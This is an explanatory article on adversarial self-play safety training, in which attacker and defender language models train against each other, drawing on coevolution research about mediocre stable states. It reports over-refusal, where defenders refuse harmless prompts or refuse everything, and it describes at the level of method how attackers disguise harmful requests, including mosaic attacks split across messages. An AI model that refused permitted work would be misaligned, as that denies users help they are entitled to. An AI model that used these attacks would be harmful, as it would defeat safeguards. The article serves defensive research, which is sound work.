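# Mediocre stable states and stalled progress when attacker and defender language models are trained against each other

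## How are an attacker and a defender language model trained against each other?

Companies train chat models to refuse dangerous requests, such as requests for malware or help with fraud. Some users get around this training with jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a dangerous request so the model answers it. Developers try to find jailbreaks before users do, which they call red teaming, and they now use other language models for much of this search. Adversarial self-play combines searching for jailbreaks and training the defender against them in a single training run. The attacker, which can be a separate model or one role of the same model, learns to write prompts that make the defender respond badly. The defender learns to answer safely while still helping with harmless requests. Each side trains on what the other writes, which is meant to keep both improving. But both may stop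 improving while the defender is still weak. Researchers who study coevolution, the joint adaptation of competing programs or species, call this a mediocre stable state.

### Why a fixed list of attacks falls behind

Ordinary safety training uses a fixed collection of attacks, which human testers write or researchers generate with known jailbreak methods. The developer trains the model to deflect them. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) points out that the resulting model remains vulnerable to adaptive attackers, who change their approach when the first one fails. The collection contains attacks that worked against earlier models but doesn't cover the weaknesses that remain in the newly trained one.

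Developers can refresh the list. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, describe the standard procedure, which is to train an attacker against the current defender, train the defender on the attacks the attacker finds, and repeat until a stopping rule is met. They consider this inefficient and potentially unstable. Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, add that the attacker overfits to weaknesses the next defender no longer has, while the defender always lags behind the newest threat.

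If the attacker changes while the defender learns, memorising particular attacks is less useful to the defender, and the attacker is rewarded for concentrating on whatever still works. This is an argument about incentives, and Paulus and colleagues only conjecture that poor training methods explain why current models still fail against adaptive attacks. The argument also depends on the attacker finding new attacks. If it repeats itself, training against it is like training on a fixed list of attacks but takes more compute.

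### One training step in Self-RedTeam

Liu's group at the University of Washington presented a simple example, Self-RedTeam, at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. The method uses one set of weights for both the attacker and the defender, and only the instructions differ.

Each training step begins with a batch of seed prompts. The researchers drew 26,000 seeds, half harmful and half harmless, from a public dataset called WildJailbreak. One example they give pairs a request for a program that deletes government files with a request for one that reads public files. The attacker is supposed to rewrite harmful seeds so that they are harder to recognize as harmful but keep their intent, and harmless seeds so that they look suspicious but remain harmless.

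Each exchange consists of one prompt and one reply. The attacker reasons privately before writing the prompt, and the defender receives only the finished prompt. The defender also reasons privately before replying.

A judge, which is a model or classifier, then scores the exchange. Self-RedTeam's main runs use WildGuard, an open moderation model with seven billion parameters. It assigns three yes-or-no labels: whether the attacker's prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal. No person reviews the exchange, so the outcome depends entirely on these labels. *WildGuard* (2024) warns that the model will sometimes be wrong, and in this setting a wrong label leads to a wrong reward.

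Liu's group treats the size of each reward as a setting. With one point for everything, the rules look like this:

| What happens | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| The reply is harmless | +1 | −1 |
| The reply is harmful | −1 | +1 |
| The defender refuses a harmful prompt or answers a harmless one | +1 | −1 |
| The defender answers a harmful prompt or refuses a harmless one | −1 | +1 |
| The rewrite stays in the seed's category, harmful or harmless | no effect | +1 (−1 if it changes category) |
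| The role's own output follows the required format | +1 (−1 if not) | +1 (−1 if not) |

The rewards in the first four rows make up the contest between attacker and defender. They are zero-sum, so one side's gain is the other's loss. A theorem that guarantees safe replies at equilibrium relies on this property. The rewards in the last two rows are for well-formed output.

Suppose the rewrite of the harmful seed keeps its intent and both roles follow the format. If the defender writes the destructive program, it loses two points in the contest and gets one for format, for a total of −1, while the attacker gets 4. If the defender refuses, it gets 3 and the attacker gets 0. The defender could also explain how agencies protect their files from deletion. If the judge does not count that as a refusal, the contest points cancel, and the defender gets 1 and the attacker 2. These rules therefore give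 a plain refusal more points than a safe and informative reply. Paulus and colleagues instead use a judge that favours replies to harmful requests that offer safe information on a related subject.

When the seed is harmless, the attacker rewrites it to look like an attack. If the defender helps anyway, it gets 3 points and the attacker gets 0. If it refuses, it gains a point for a harmless reply and loses one for refusing without cause. Those two points cancel, so the contest itself is a draw, though the defender ends with 1 point and the attacker with 2. With equal weights, a draw is the best the attacker can do on a harmless prompt, because even a defender that gives a harmful answer still gains the point for answering.

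Without harmless seeds, a defender could earn the maximum reward by refusing everything. To prevent this, Bullwinkel and colleagues mix harmless requests into every defender batch and reward helpful answers to them. The WildJailbreak dataset, introduced in *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), includes harmless prompts written in the style of attacks, because training only on harmful ones can teach a model to refuse anything that resembles an attack.

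The reward for staying in category preserves this mix of harmful and harmless prompts. Only a harmful prompt can win the contest outright, so without this reward the attacker would have good reason to turn every harmless seed into a harmful prompt. When each rule is worth one point, the penalty for switching cancels the extra gain even when the attack succeeds.

### From rewards to new weights

A language model assigns a probability to every text it could write. Reinforcement learning changes the weights so that texts with high rewards become more probable, and the basic tool is the policy gradient:

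$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\,A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big]$$

Here $x$ is what the role reads, $y$ is what it writes, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ gives to that text. $J$ is the expected reward. The gradient of the log-probability is the direction to move the weights to make $y$ more likely. The advantage, $A$, measures how much better $y$ did than some baseline. The weights move in that direction if $A$ is positive and the opposite way if it is negative. If $A$ is zero, the exchange has no effect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) writes several common training methods in this form. They differ mainly in where the texts come from and what replaces $A$.

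Left alone, this procedure can push a model towards odd texts that happen to please the judge. Most systems therefore deduct a penalty for drifting from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The setting $\beta$ controls how much reward a model loses for drifting from its reference model. When the trained model assigns a text ten times the probability that the reference model does, the deduction is about 2.3 times $\beta$. Paulus and colleagues give each player its own reference model and remark that the penalty keeps both within human-readable language. The penalty also means that either player gains from a strategy far from its starting point only if the extra reward exceeds the deduction.

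That leaves the advantage. *DeepSeekMath* introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model writes several replies to the same prompt and the algorithm grades each one against the rest:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose the defender writes four replies to one attack, and three are safe (reward 1) while one is not (reward 0). The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each safe reply gets an advantage of about +0.58 and the unsafe one gets about −1.73. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that dividing by the standard deviation produces larger advantages on prompts where nearly all replies earn the same reward. For example, one unsafe reply among sixteen would get about −3.9. When all the replies earn the same reward, the formula becomes zero divided by zero,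 so Bullwinkel and colleagues set the advantage to zero, and the group contributes nothing to learning.

Self-RedTeam uses REINFORCE++, a relative of this method, although Paulus and colleagues describe it as GRPO-like. In *REINFORCE++*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compare each reward with the mean and standard deviation of the entire batch. They argue that using small groups makes the estimate of the advantage unstable, and also biased, because the same few rewards determine both the numerator and the denominator. They also object that a reply earns credit for beating the others in its group even if all of them are poor. With batch-wide comparison, when every reply to a prompt fails, training still pushes the model away from those replies, provided that it did better elsewhere in the batch.

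Self-RedTeam makes this comparison separately for the attacker and the defender, which Liu's group found particularly important for good performance. A likely reason is that the two roles typically earn different rewards. If the defender wins most exchanges and the algorithm averages both roles' rewards together, nearly all the attacker's texts score below the average, and the update discourages the better attacks along with the worse ones.

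The algorithm then uses both roles' texts to update the shared weights, and the next step begins. The group's main version also includes ordinary supervised training on everyday prompts and answers, because training on the game rewards alone tended to make the model worse at open-ended conversation.

### One model or two, in turns or together

Self-RedTeam uses shared-model self-play, in which one set of weights plays both attacker and defender. The researchers chose this partly because a second model would double the memory needed or force them to move weights in and out of memory. They also wanted the attacks to expose the model's own weaknesses, which an outside attacker might miss. Self-play took moderately longer than training the defender alone on fixed attacks, at 2 hours 43 minutes versus 1 hour 51 minutes on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model.

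Paulus and colleagues use two separate models in their system, AdvGame, arguing that sharing one model can entangle the two roles' objectives. AdvGame updates both models at the same time. Its judge picks the better of two candidates instead of giving numerical scores, because language models tend to be more reliable at comparing answers than at scoring a single answer.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also use two models, but train them in turns. The attacker trains for a set number of steps while the defender stays frozen, and then they swap roles. Before this alternation begins, the attacker trains on its own for a period so that the defender does not dominate from the start.

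Alternation makes the learning model's task easier because its opponent is frozen during each turn, but it also lets the model tailor itself to that one opponent. How much this matters depends on the length of the turns. Very long turns bring back the sequential loop that Paulus and colleagues criticise, and very short ones come close to simultaneous updating, so knowing only that a system alternates reveals little about how it will behave.

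### Scores and benchmarks

Researchers report the defender's safety mostly as attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that produce a harmful response. Lower is better for the defender. A model can reach a low rate by refusing too much, so they also measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Five test sets come up again and again:

- *HarmBench* (2024) offers 510 harmful behaviours and a standard procedure for comparing attacks and defences.
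- WildJailbreak has four parts, plain and adversarial versions of both harmful and harmless prompts.
- DAN, short for "do anything now", takes its name from a family of jailbreaks in *Do Anything Now* (2023), a study of prompts that circulated in online communities.
- WildGuardTest comes from the makers of the WildGuard judge and concentrates on difficult adversarial prompts and on refusals.
- *XSTest* (2023) has 250 safe prompts that look unsafe, to catch over-refusal, and 200 unsafe counterparts, to catch models that simply agree to everything.

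Some of these tests use data similar to the training data. Self-RedTeam takes its seeds from the plain parts of WildJailbreak and tests on the adversarial parts, so a good score there is weaker evidence of general robustness than a good score on attacks from other sources.

The tests also differ greatly in difficulty, so an attack success rate means little without the name of the test. Before any self-play, Liu's group found that attacks on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, succeeded 86% of the time on WildJailbreak's adversarial harmful prompts, 39% on DAN, 30% on the adversarial part of WildGuardTest and 28% on ready-made HarmBench attacks. The same model answered 95% of XSTest's safe prompts.

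### When both curves go flat

Researchers usually run benchmarks at the end of training. Until then, they mainly have the rewards to track, with one curve for each role. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained until the rewards of both sides converged, and checked that helpfulness on harmless requests stayed high. This is a reasonable way to decide when to stop, because in most machine learning a flat curve means the model has learned about as much as it will from that setup.

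A reward curve is harder to interpret in self-play because each side's reward depends on its opponent. A defender that wins nine exchanges out of ten may be strong, or its attacker may be weak. If both reward curves go flat, the two models may be improving at the same pace, or both may have stopped learning.

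## What is a mediocre stable state?

The term comes from 1990s research on programs that learned games by playing each other. Pollack and Blair, in *Why did TD-Gammon Work?* (1996), warned that such programs can appear to have finished learning when they have only settled into endless draws, or into "a long term cooperation which merely mimics competition". Each program does well enough against the other that neither is pushed to change, but a competent outsider would beat both. Pollack and Blair compare this to a classroom where the student answers every question correctly and gives the teacher good evaluations for not asking harder ones.

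### Scores that depend on the opponent

Evolutionary computation improves programs by changing them at random and keeping the versions that score best, usually on a fixed test. Angeline and Pollack (1993) argued in *Competitive Environments Evolve Better Solutions for Complex Tasks* that writing such a test takes a lot of knowledge about the problem, and that for many complex tasks nobody can write one. They instead scored programs by how well they did against the rest of the current population, and showed that this can train more robust programs than a fixed test.

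Like a reward curve in self-play, a competitive score only measures how well a program does against its current opponents. In *Rules of Engagement*, a doctoral thesis on how coevolution goes wrong, Cartlidge (2004) points out that scores from different generations are not comparable. A program's score may rise because it got better, or because both sides got worse and its opponents got worse faster. *Coevolutionary Statics*, a workshop presentation, traces both collusion and mediocre stable states to this lack of objective information. *The challenge of accurate evaluation* notes that opponents that merely change over time do not guarantee overall progress.

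Cartlidge gives an example in which one population of programs generates coin tosses and another predicts them. Ideally the tosses are random and each predictor guesses heads or tails with equal probability, so every program wins half the time. But every program also wins half the time if the tosses are random and half the predictors always guess heads while the other half always guess tails. Anyone who noticed a single predictor's habit could beat it on every toss, yet it scores the same as an ideal predictor.

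In adversarial self-play, the judge labels each reply on its own merits, but the average of those labels is still relative to the current attacker because it covers only the prompts that attacker writes.

### The backgammon experiment

Pollack and Blair became interested in these standoffs because a backgammon program seemed to have avoided them. In 1992 Gerald Tesauro of IBM trained a neural network by having it play the game against itself, and a later version, TD-Gammon, reached world master level. Earlier self-taught programs had usually developed odd strategies that did badly against other opponents.

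In *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, Pollack and Blair (1998) replaced Tesauro's learning algorithm with about the simplest method available to test whether the algorithm explained the difference. They set all 3,980 weights of a network to zero, added random noise to create a challenger, and kept the challenger if it won more than half the games in a series.

The networks improved quickly at first but then "sank into mediocrity". Pollack and Blair blamed luck. Two similar players may need hundreds of games to show which is better, so lucky novices kept replacing good champions. To reduce its effect, they had the players play pairs of games with the same dice rolls, and when a challenger won, they moved the champion's weights only 5% of the way towards the challenger's. They also required challengers to win more games as training went on. After 100,000 generations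 the network won 40% of its games against Pubeval, a moderately good program that Tesauro had trained on expert preferences.

The early plateau therefore wasn't a mediocre stable state in the sense they later defined. Noisy scoring was enough to cause it, and better comparisons got rid of it.

### Learning as a game between teacher and student

Pollack and Blair explained how self-play can get stuck even when the scoring works by describing learning itself as a game, the meta-game of learning. A teacher asks questions to expose a student's weaknesses, and the student tries to placate the teacher and avoid correction. In self-play, the two players teach each other. A move in the meta-game is a change to a player's strategy, and the player can make only the changes its training method allows.

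The outcome depends largely on how the meta-game rewards the teacher. A teacher rewarded when the student succeeds may ask questions that are too easy, and one rewarded when the student fails may ask questions that are too hard. Sklar, Blair and Pollack (1998), in *Co-evolutionary Learning*, applied this to tutoring software and found a poor equilibrium in both cases, with students either stuck on familiar material or too confused to progress. Cartlidge reports that Ficici and Pollack made a similar point in 1998 when they wrote of keeping a task learnable.

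Players in self-play can avoid beating each other, even though their equal strength appears to solve the problem of opponents that are too easy or too hard. In the first version of the backgammon experiment, the champion kept its weights unless the challenger won more than half the games, so a draw was as good as a win for the champion. A chess program under that rule could aim for draws or always play the same style of game. Where draws are impossible, two players could take turns losing on purpose, a kind of arrangement that Pollack and Blair credit to Peter Angeline's 1994 work on the iterated prisoner's dilemma.

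They describe all these arrangements as Nash equilibria of the meta-game, meaning that neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy. They call such equilibria "mediocre stable states."

### Collusion without intent

Researchers call this collusion, but it doesn't require intent to cooperate. Cartlidge compares it to the Western Front in the First World War, where soldiers on both sides avoided killing unnecessarily and fired their artillery at the same time each day. The truce ended only after officers rotated the troops and ordered raids. Funes, Sklar and colleagues found a similar "live and let live" problem among game-playing programs they evolved against each other and against people.

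Blair and Pollack, in *What makes a good co-evolutionary learning environment?* (1997), show how selection alone could produce such an arrangement. Suppose a game has two regions, X and Y, perhaps two styles of play. A player that is good at X gains by steering games into X. The more often games go there, the more the player benefits from specialising in X, and the less its skill at Y matters.

An opponent can break this loop. If player A always steers into X, player B benefits from getting good at X, and A's habit stops working. But if B can steer too, its new skill gives it a reason to choose X as well. That rewards A for specialising further, and neither player practises Y. Coevolution removes some traps and creates others. Blair was still teaching this two decades later in his lecture notes, *Coevolution* (2018).

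In a single exchange between an attacker and a defender, only the attacker can steer it, because it writes the prompt. By Blair and Pollack's reasoning, a defender that gets good at blocking one family of attacks should therefore push the attacker towards another. The pair can get stuck only if something weakens that pressure.

### An example with two families of attack

Suppose attacks from family 1 succeed 10% of the time because the defender blocks the rest. Blocking more would mean refusing harmless requests that resemble them, which would hurt the defender more than it helped. Attacks from family 2 succeed 60% of the time once the attacker has fully learned them. When it has only half learned them, they succeed 5% of the time, and the next several training steps don't raise that rate.

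If the attacker uses family 2 for a share $p$ of its attacks, and these succeed at a rate $q$, its overall success rate is

$$S = 0.10\,(1-p) + q\,p$$

Using family 2 slightly more often changes $S$ in proportion to $q - 0.10$. This difference is negative while $q$ is 0.05, so training reduces $p$.

Say the attacker writes 1,000 prompts, 950 from family 1 and 50 from family 2. On average, family 1 produces 95 successes and family 2 produces 2.5, for an overall success rate of 9.75%. Family 2 prompts succeed 5% of the time, which is 4.75 percentage points below the overall rate, so the policy gradient makes them less probable.

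The attacker could also gain by getting better at family 2, but the benefit of raising $q$ is proportional to $p$, so it shrinks as the attacker uses family 2 less. Steps that don't raise $q$ give training nothing to reinforce. If family 2 is far from the attacker's original behaviour, the penalty for drifting from the reference model makes moving to it even harder.

The attacker therefore stays with family 1. The defender never encounters family 2, so it gets no reward for learning to resist it. The attack success rate measured during training is 10%, but someone who already knows family 2 would succeed 60% of the time.

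If the attacker could pick any strategy, this state would not be a Nash equilibrium, because switching to the fully learned version of family 2 would raise its success rate by 50 points. The pair is stuck only in the meta-game, where the attacker has to move toward that strategy in small steps and none of the first steps raises its success rate.

Zero-sum rewards also don't guarantee that training will avoid a mediocre stable state. Pollack and Blair write that players go round in mediocre circles only in games that are not zero-sum, and that appropriate self-play in zero-sum games can lead both players to optimal play. But in the example, even if the defender loses exactly as much as the attacker gains from each successful attack, the attacker still doesn't find the better strategy, because the training method can't cross the gap to it.

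The attacker stays with family 1 partly because those attacks still succeed 10% of the time. This helps hide the defender's 60% weakness to family 2, which doesn't show up in training. If the defender could cut family 1's success rate to 3% without refusing too many harmless requests, even half-learned attacks from family 2, which succeed 5% of the time, would do better. The attacker would then start to switch, and the defender would face family 2 attacks before the attacker had become good at them.

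Opponents sometimes find the weakness that matters. In *A comparison of evolutionary and coevolutionary search*, Pagie and Mitchell evolved simple programs called cellular automata to decide whether a string of 149 digits contained more 1s or more 0s. A common but mediocre strategy is to look for a long run of one digit, which typically classifies 55% to 72% of difficult strings correctly. When a fixed procedure generated the test strings, evolution found a better class of strategy in only 2 of 100 runs.

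When the strings evolved as well, it did so in 86. The strings developed misleading runs, such as a block of 1s in a string made up mostly of 0s, and programs that relied on the shortcut started to fail. A run of about seven digits can be enough to mislead such a program, so the strings may not have needed to change much. Pagie and Mitchell also found signs that the winning programs could become less general, because they had adapted to the particular strings that evolved against them.

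### Other reasons why progress stops

A flat score can have causes other than a mediocre stable state, and some other failures don't produce a flat score. The table compares a mediocre stable state with three other failures and a true optimum.

| Situation | What each side is doing | What the training scores show |
|---|---|---|
| Mediocre stable state | The attacker repeats attacks that work moderately well. The defender handles those and never meets others that would beat it. | Both are steady, possibly at a level that looks respectable. |
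| Disengagement | One side wins almost every contest. The losing side has few successes to learn from, and the winning side has few failures. | One score is near its maximum and the other near its minimum. |
| Cycling | The attacker moves between families and returns to old ones. The defender relearns old defences and drops newer ones. | Both rise and fall repeatedly, although averages over a long period may look flat. |
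| Forgetting | The attacker has stopped using some attacks, and the defender has lost the ability to block them. | The defender's score can stay level or even improve, because the lost skill goes untested. |
| True optimum | Both sides play as well as the game allows, so neither has anything left to learn. | Both are steady, possibly at the same level as in a mediocre stable state. |

Cartlidge describes disengagement as a loss of selection pressure. If every attack fails, the attacker's better and worse attempts earn the same score, and both sides drift, accumulating harmful changes that selection doesn't remove. In a mediocre stable state, selection pressure remains, but it pushes the players back to their current strategies when they try something else. In the two-family example, the attacker loses reward whenever it tries family 2.

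The categories can overlap. Cartlidge also classifies the coin-toss standoff as disengagement, which he calls "collusive" in this case. He does so because scores no longer distinguish good players from bad ones, even though selection still works against a predictor that changes its habitual behavior.

Disengagement can even follow from success. In Cartlidge's example, a population of programs that sort lists evolves against a population of difficult lists. Once the programs can sort every list, all lists are equally useless as tests, so the list population drifts. A defender that really blocked every attack would leave its attacker in the same position.

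Earlier work on the digit-counting task clearly showed cycling. Some programs gave the same answer to every string. When most of them answered "more 0s", strings with more 1s spread through the test population. Programs that always answered "more 1s" then took over, and strings with more 0s spread again. Pagie and Mitchell report that both populations oscillated at a similar rate. Each of these programs could do well for a while, although a fixed answer is right for only about half of random strings.

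Forgetting can help sustain a cycle, since an old attack works again once the defender loses its defence against it, and the attacker may return to it. If the attacker never does, the defender stays vulnerable and its training score doesn't change. Cartlidge attributes forgetting to the same relative scoring, because a program gets no credit for keeping a skill that no current opponent tests.

He also describes overspecialisation, where the players keep getting better at too narrow a skill. In his example, tennis players exploit their opponents' slow reactions by hitting the ball harder and harder, and neglect accuracy, agility and stamina. Training does improve their game, but not in a way that will help against an all-round player. A defender could overspecialise by becoming excellent at blocking only one family of attacks.

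### Why backgammon largely escaped

Pollack and Blair's explanation is based mainly on the game itself. Backgammon has no draws, so players cannot settle into drawing every game. The dice lead players into positions they would not have chosen, which makes it hard to keep to one narrow style. With a few exceptions late in the game, any position can lead to any other, so no single move can keep play in one region. A player would have to keep steering toward that region throughout the game.

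Throwing games doesn't work well either, because early mistakes seldom decide the result. Pollack and Blair had their best network play itself, took 100 positions at each stage of the game, and played each one out with 200 different dice sequences. While the two sides' pieces still had to pass each other, the chance of winning typically stayed between about 15% and 85%, so a player that tried to throw a game might win it anyway. They conjecture that these reversals also help learning more directly, because nearly every position can still be won or lost.

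Randomness alone isn't enough on this account. Monopoly also has dice, but an early advantage in buying property tends to grow. Blair and Pollack add that backgammon has many separate skills, such as blocking and racing, which a player can improve in different orders. They also looked at simulated creatures that evolved to compete for a cube. In that contest, speed and distance can change gradually, and no natural barrier separates one style from another.

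This explanation is tentative, because Pollack and Blair didn't change the rules of backgammon to see which features mattered. Their replications also show that the game didn't guarantee success. When they trained ten more networks on the original schedule for raising the number of wins a challenger needed, only one became competitive. They concluded that the schedule had made it too hard too early for challengers to win. When they tied the increases to how often challengers were winning, all ten networks became competitive.

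In *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"*, Tesauro (1998) also disputed the comparison with his own work. He tested his 1992 networks against Pubeval and found that they did substantially better than Pollack and Blair's players. He suggested that Pollack and Blair's simpler method had learned only a linear approximation to good play. This weakens their claim that the learning algorithm mattered little. Their finding that self-play can make real progress in backgammon even with a crude method still stands, but it is unclear how much better their players might have become with a different one.

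### How language model training compares

Language model safety training shares some of these conditions. There are many ways to disguise a request, so an attacker should have many ways to improve. Unlike the backgammon networks, the attacker also starts from a pretrained model, which may already have learned enough about an attack family to skip the early steps that earn no reward. If the attacker in the two-family example could produce a nearly complete family 2 attack even occasionally, reinforcement learning would have successes to reinforce.

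Self-RedTeam, unlike backgammon, allows draws, but endless draws are not its most likely mediocre stable state. A defender that draws by refusing a harmless prompt would have won by answering, so the reward favors answering if the defender can distinguish harmless prompts from harmful ones.

The bigger difference is in the randomness. Self-RedTeam draws its seed prompts from a large collection, which forces the attacker to deal with many subjects, much as dice force a backgammon player to deal with many positions. But the attacker still chooses the disguise. It could use the same one for requests about malware and fraud, in which case the variety of seeds would not lead it to family 2. Language models choose their words partly at random, which produces some exploration, but training changes the probabilities, whereas it doesn't change the odds of dice. As the attacker learns to prefer family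 1, it samples family 2 less and less.

A single exchange also lacks backgammon's movement from one position to another. The attacker can keep the whole contest within family 1 by making one decision, and it has the same choice in the next contest. A longer conversation might reach new situations, but only if the players' own moves led there.

The remaining condition is continuity. Here the comparison depends on facts about attacks that can't be learned from the backgammon work. If an attacker can turn one family of attacks into another through small changes that each work a little better, it won't get stuck as it does in the example. But if the intermediate versions work worse than its current attacks, more training of the same kind will tend to keep it where it is.

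## Does reaching an equilibrium mean the defender is safe and useful?

Liu's group justifies self-play with a theorem that the defender answers every prompt safely if it and the attacker reach a Nash equilibrium. The proof holds under its assumptions, but a defender that refuses everything also satisfies the theorem. The theorem also doesn't apply to two models that have only stopped improving, like the pair stuck on family 1 in the earlier example.

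### The theorem and its proof

The theorem is about a simplified version of the game. The attacker sends a prompt, the defender replies, and the judge gives the defender a reward between −1 and 1. The attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's. An unsafe reply earns the defender −1, and a safe one earns 0 or more. A plain refusal earns 0 because it is safe but unhelpful.

Let $V$ be the defender's average reward when both sides play their equilibrium strategies. The proof then takes four steps:

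1. The defender could refuse every prompt and earn 0. At an equilibrium it can't gain by switching, so $V \ge 0$.
2. Suppose the defender would reply unsafely to some prompt. An attacker that sent only this prompt would hold the defender to −1.
3. The attacker can't gain by switching either, so it must already be holding the defender to −1. That means $V \le -1$.
4. $V$ can't be both at least 0 and at most −1, so there is no such prompt.

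The attacker only has to be able to use the prompt in step 2, even if it never does. The theorem is attractive because it therefore covers prompts that never came up in training or in any benchmark.

### What the proof takes for granted

"Safe" here means the judge gave the reply a reward of at least 0. If the judge misclassifies a harmful reply as harmless, the attacker gets no reward for eliciting it, and an equilibrium defender could give that reply every time.

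The proof also assumes that the attacker will switch to any prompt that works better. The attacker in the pair stuck on family 1 doesn't, so the guarantee doesn't apply to that pair, even if its reward curves are flat.

Coming close to an equilibrium is nearly as good as reaching one, as long as closeness is measured against every possible prompt. Suppose neither side could gain more than $\varepsilon$ by switching to any other strategy. Then $V$ is at least $-\varepsilon$, and no single prompt can push the defender's average reward below $-2\varepsilon$. If the best safe reply to a harmful prompt earns 0, the defender replies unsafely to it at most $2\varepsilon$ of the time, which is 10% when $\varepsilon$ is 0.05. In the two-family example, the attacker could gain 0.5 by switching to fully learned family 2 attacks, so the bound is an uninformative 100%.

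The proof in the appendix also treats the defender as giving one fixed reply to each prompt, whereas language models choose their replies partly at random. Wen, He and colleagues (2026), whose *MAGIC* method trains a separate attacker and defender in turns, object that the theorem therefore guarantees safety only on average.

They are right about prompts the attacker doesn't use. For prompts it does use, the defender would gain by replacing any unsafe reply with a refusal, so at an equilibrium it never gives one. For unused prompts, the proof shows only that the average reward is at least 0. If a safe reply earns 0.5 and the defender replies unsafely with probability $q$, this requires

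$$0.5\,(1-q) - q \ge 0, \quad\text{so}\quad q \le \tfrac{1}{3}$$

The defender could therefore reply unsafely a third of the time to a prompt the attacker never sends. This can happen where a safe reply is helpful enough to earn a positive reward, but not where refusal is the best safe reply, because any unsafe reply would then pull the average below 0.

Self-RedTeam's actual rewards also include the points for format and for staying in category, which Liu's group interprets as limits on which strategies are allowed. For example, defenders must not refuse harmless requests. The group claims in the appendix that the theorem applies "verbatim" to this restricted game, but in step 1 the defender refuses everything, which the restriction forbids.

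One way to repair the proof is to have the defender switch to refusing harmful prompts and helping with harmless ones, which also earns at least 0. This requires assuming that some allowed defender can tell the two kinds of prompt apart, and the repaired proof covers only the prompts that an allowed attacker could send.

### Always refusing can be an equilibrium

*The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) shows that the theorem's assumptions allow very different equilibria. These range from a defender that refuses everything to an ideal defender, which the paper calls an oracle, that handles every harmful prompt safely and gives the most helpful safe reply to every harmless one.

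A toy game shows how both can be equilibria. The defender's rewards are:

| | Harmful prompt | Harmless prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The defender answers | −1 | +0.5 |
| The defender refuses | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the attacker can send any prompt. It sends only harmful prompts to the ideal defender, because a harmless one would give the defender 0.5. Every prompt earns the attacker 0 against a defender that always refuses, so it gains nothing by switching from harmful prompts to harmless ones. No defender can earn more than 0 when all the prompts are harmful, so both defenders are in equilibrium with this attacker, and the value of the game is 0 in both cases. The same is true of a defender that refuses every harmful prompt and helps with, say, 30% of harmless ones.

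The equal values follow from John von Neumann's 1928 result on finite zero-sum games, which implies that all equilibria of such a game have the same payoff. *Beyond Local Nash Equilibria for Adversarial Networks* (Oliehoek, Savani and colleagues, 2018) cites this result and concludes that a player in such a game needn't care which equilibrium it reaches. But the defenders in the toy game differ only in how they treat harmless prompts, which would matter a great deal to users of a chat model. The attacker never sends such prompts, so all the defenders get the same training reward.

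This result depends on the attacker sending almost nothing but harmful prompts. La Malfa and colleagues start from such an attacker and prove that moving a share $\delta$ of its probability to other prompts changes the defender's average reward by at most $2\delta$. If the attacker in the toy game sent 5% harmless prompts, the ideal defender would earn 0.025, well within the bound of 0.1. Always refusing would no longer be an exact equilibrium, but the defender would gain very little by changing strategy.

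Now suppose the rules require half the prompts to be harmless. Always refusing still earns 0, while the ideal defender earns 0 on the harmful half and 0.5 on the harmless half, for an average of 0.25. Always refusing is no longer a best reply, so it can't be part of an equilibrium. Self-RedTeam includes harmless seeds for this reason.

The fix works only if the defender can tell harmless prompts from harmful ones. If it answers a share $u$ of the harmless prompts and a share $v$ of the harmful ones, its average reward is

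$$0.25\,u - 0.5\,v$$

Answering some prompts is better than always refusing only if the defender answers harmless prompts more than twice as often as harmful ones. A defender that answers 30% of harmless prompts and 20% of harmful ones earns −0.025, so it would do better to refuse everything. The attacker is trained to make the two kinds of prompt hard to tell apart.

### The rewards Self-RedTeam trains on

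The scoring rules Self-RedTeam actually uses differ from the theorem's simplified game. With one point per rule, and ignoring the points for format and category, the defender gets 2 for refusing a harmful prompt and 2 for safely helping with a harmless one. It gets 0 for refusing a harmless prompt and also 0 for giving a harmful answer to one, so a reward of 0 doesn't show that a reply was safe.

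But these rules favour the ideal defender more strongly than the simplified game does. An ideal defender earns 2, the maximum, on every prompt, so the game's value is 2. If a defender averaged less than 2 on any prompt, an attacker free to choose its prompts would switch to that one. At an equilibrium the defender must therefore refuse every harmful prompt and help with every harmless one. This holds even if the defender's replies are random, because it can average 2 only by earning 2 every time.

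Always refusing is therefore an equilibrium in the theorem's game but not under these rewards. The stronger conclusion still holds only if the judge is accurate, the attacker can find any prompt, and the defender can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones.

In tests, a defender trained with Self-RedTeam still complied with most harmless prompts, with little or no drop from before training. La Malfa and colleagues found that a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model complied with 91.2% of XSTest's safe prompts before training and 88.8% after it. On WildJailbreak's adversarial harmless prompts, it complied 99.2% of the time both before and after.

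Wen and colleagues also trained a defender without an attacker, using reinforcement learning on only plain harmful prompts. Its compliance with WildJailbreak's adversarial harmless prompts fell from 99.2% to 49.6%, while the full method, which mixes in harmless prompts, kept it at 96.8%. The harmful-only defender still answered 99.6% of XSTest's safe prompts, more than the original model did, which suggests that it had learned to refuse harmless prompts when they resemble attacks but not when they are plainly worded.

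### When no ideal defender exists

Even a defender with excellent judgement may be unable to be both safe and helpful in conversations. *Reflections and Fragments* (La Malfa, Cohen et al., 2026) studies mosaic attacks, which split a harmful request into several messages that each look harmless. The same message might be an ordinary question in one conversation and the last piece of an attack in another. A defender that sees only the current message has to treat both cases alike, so it can guarantee safety only by refusing both.

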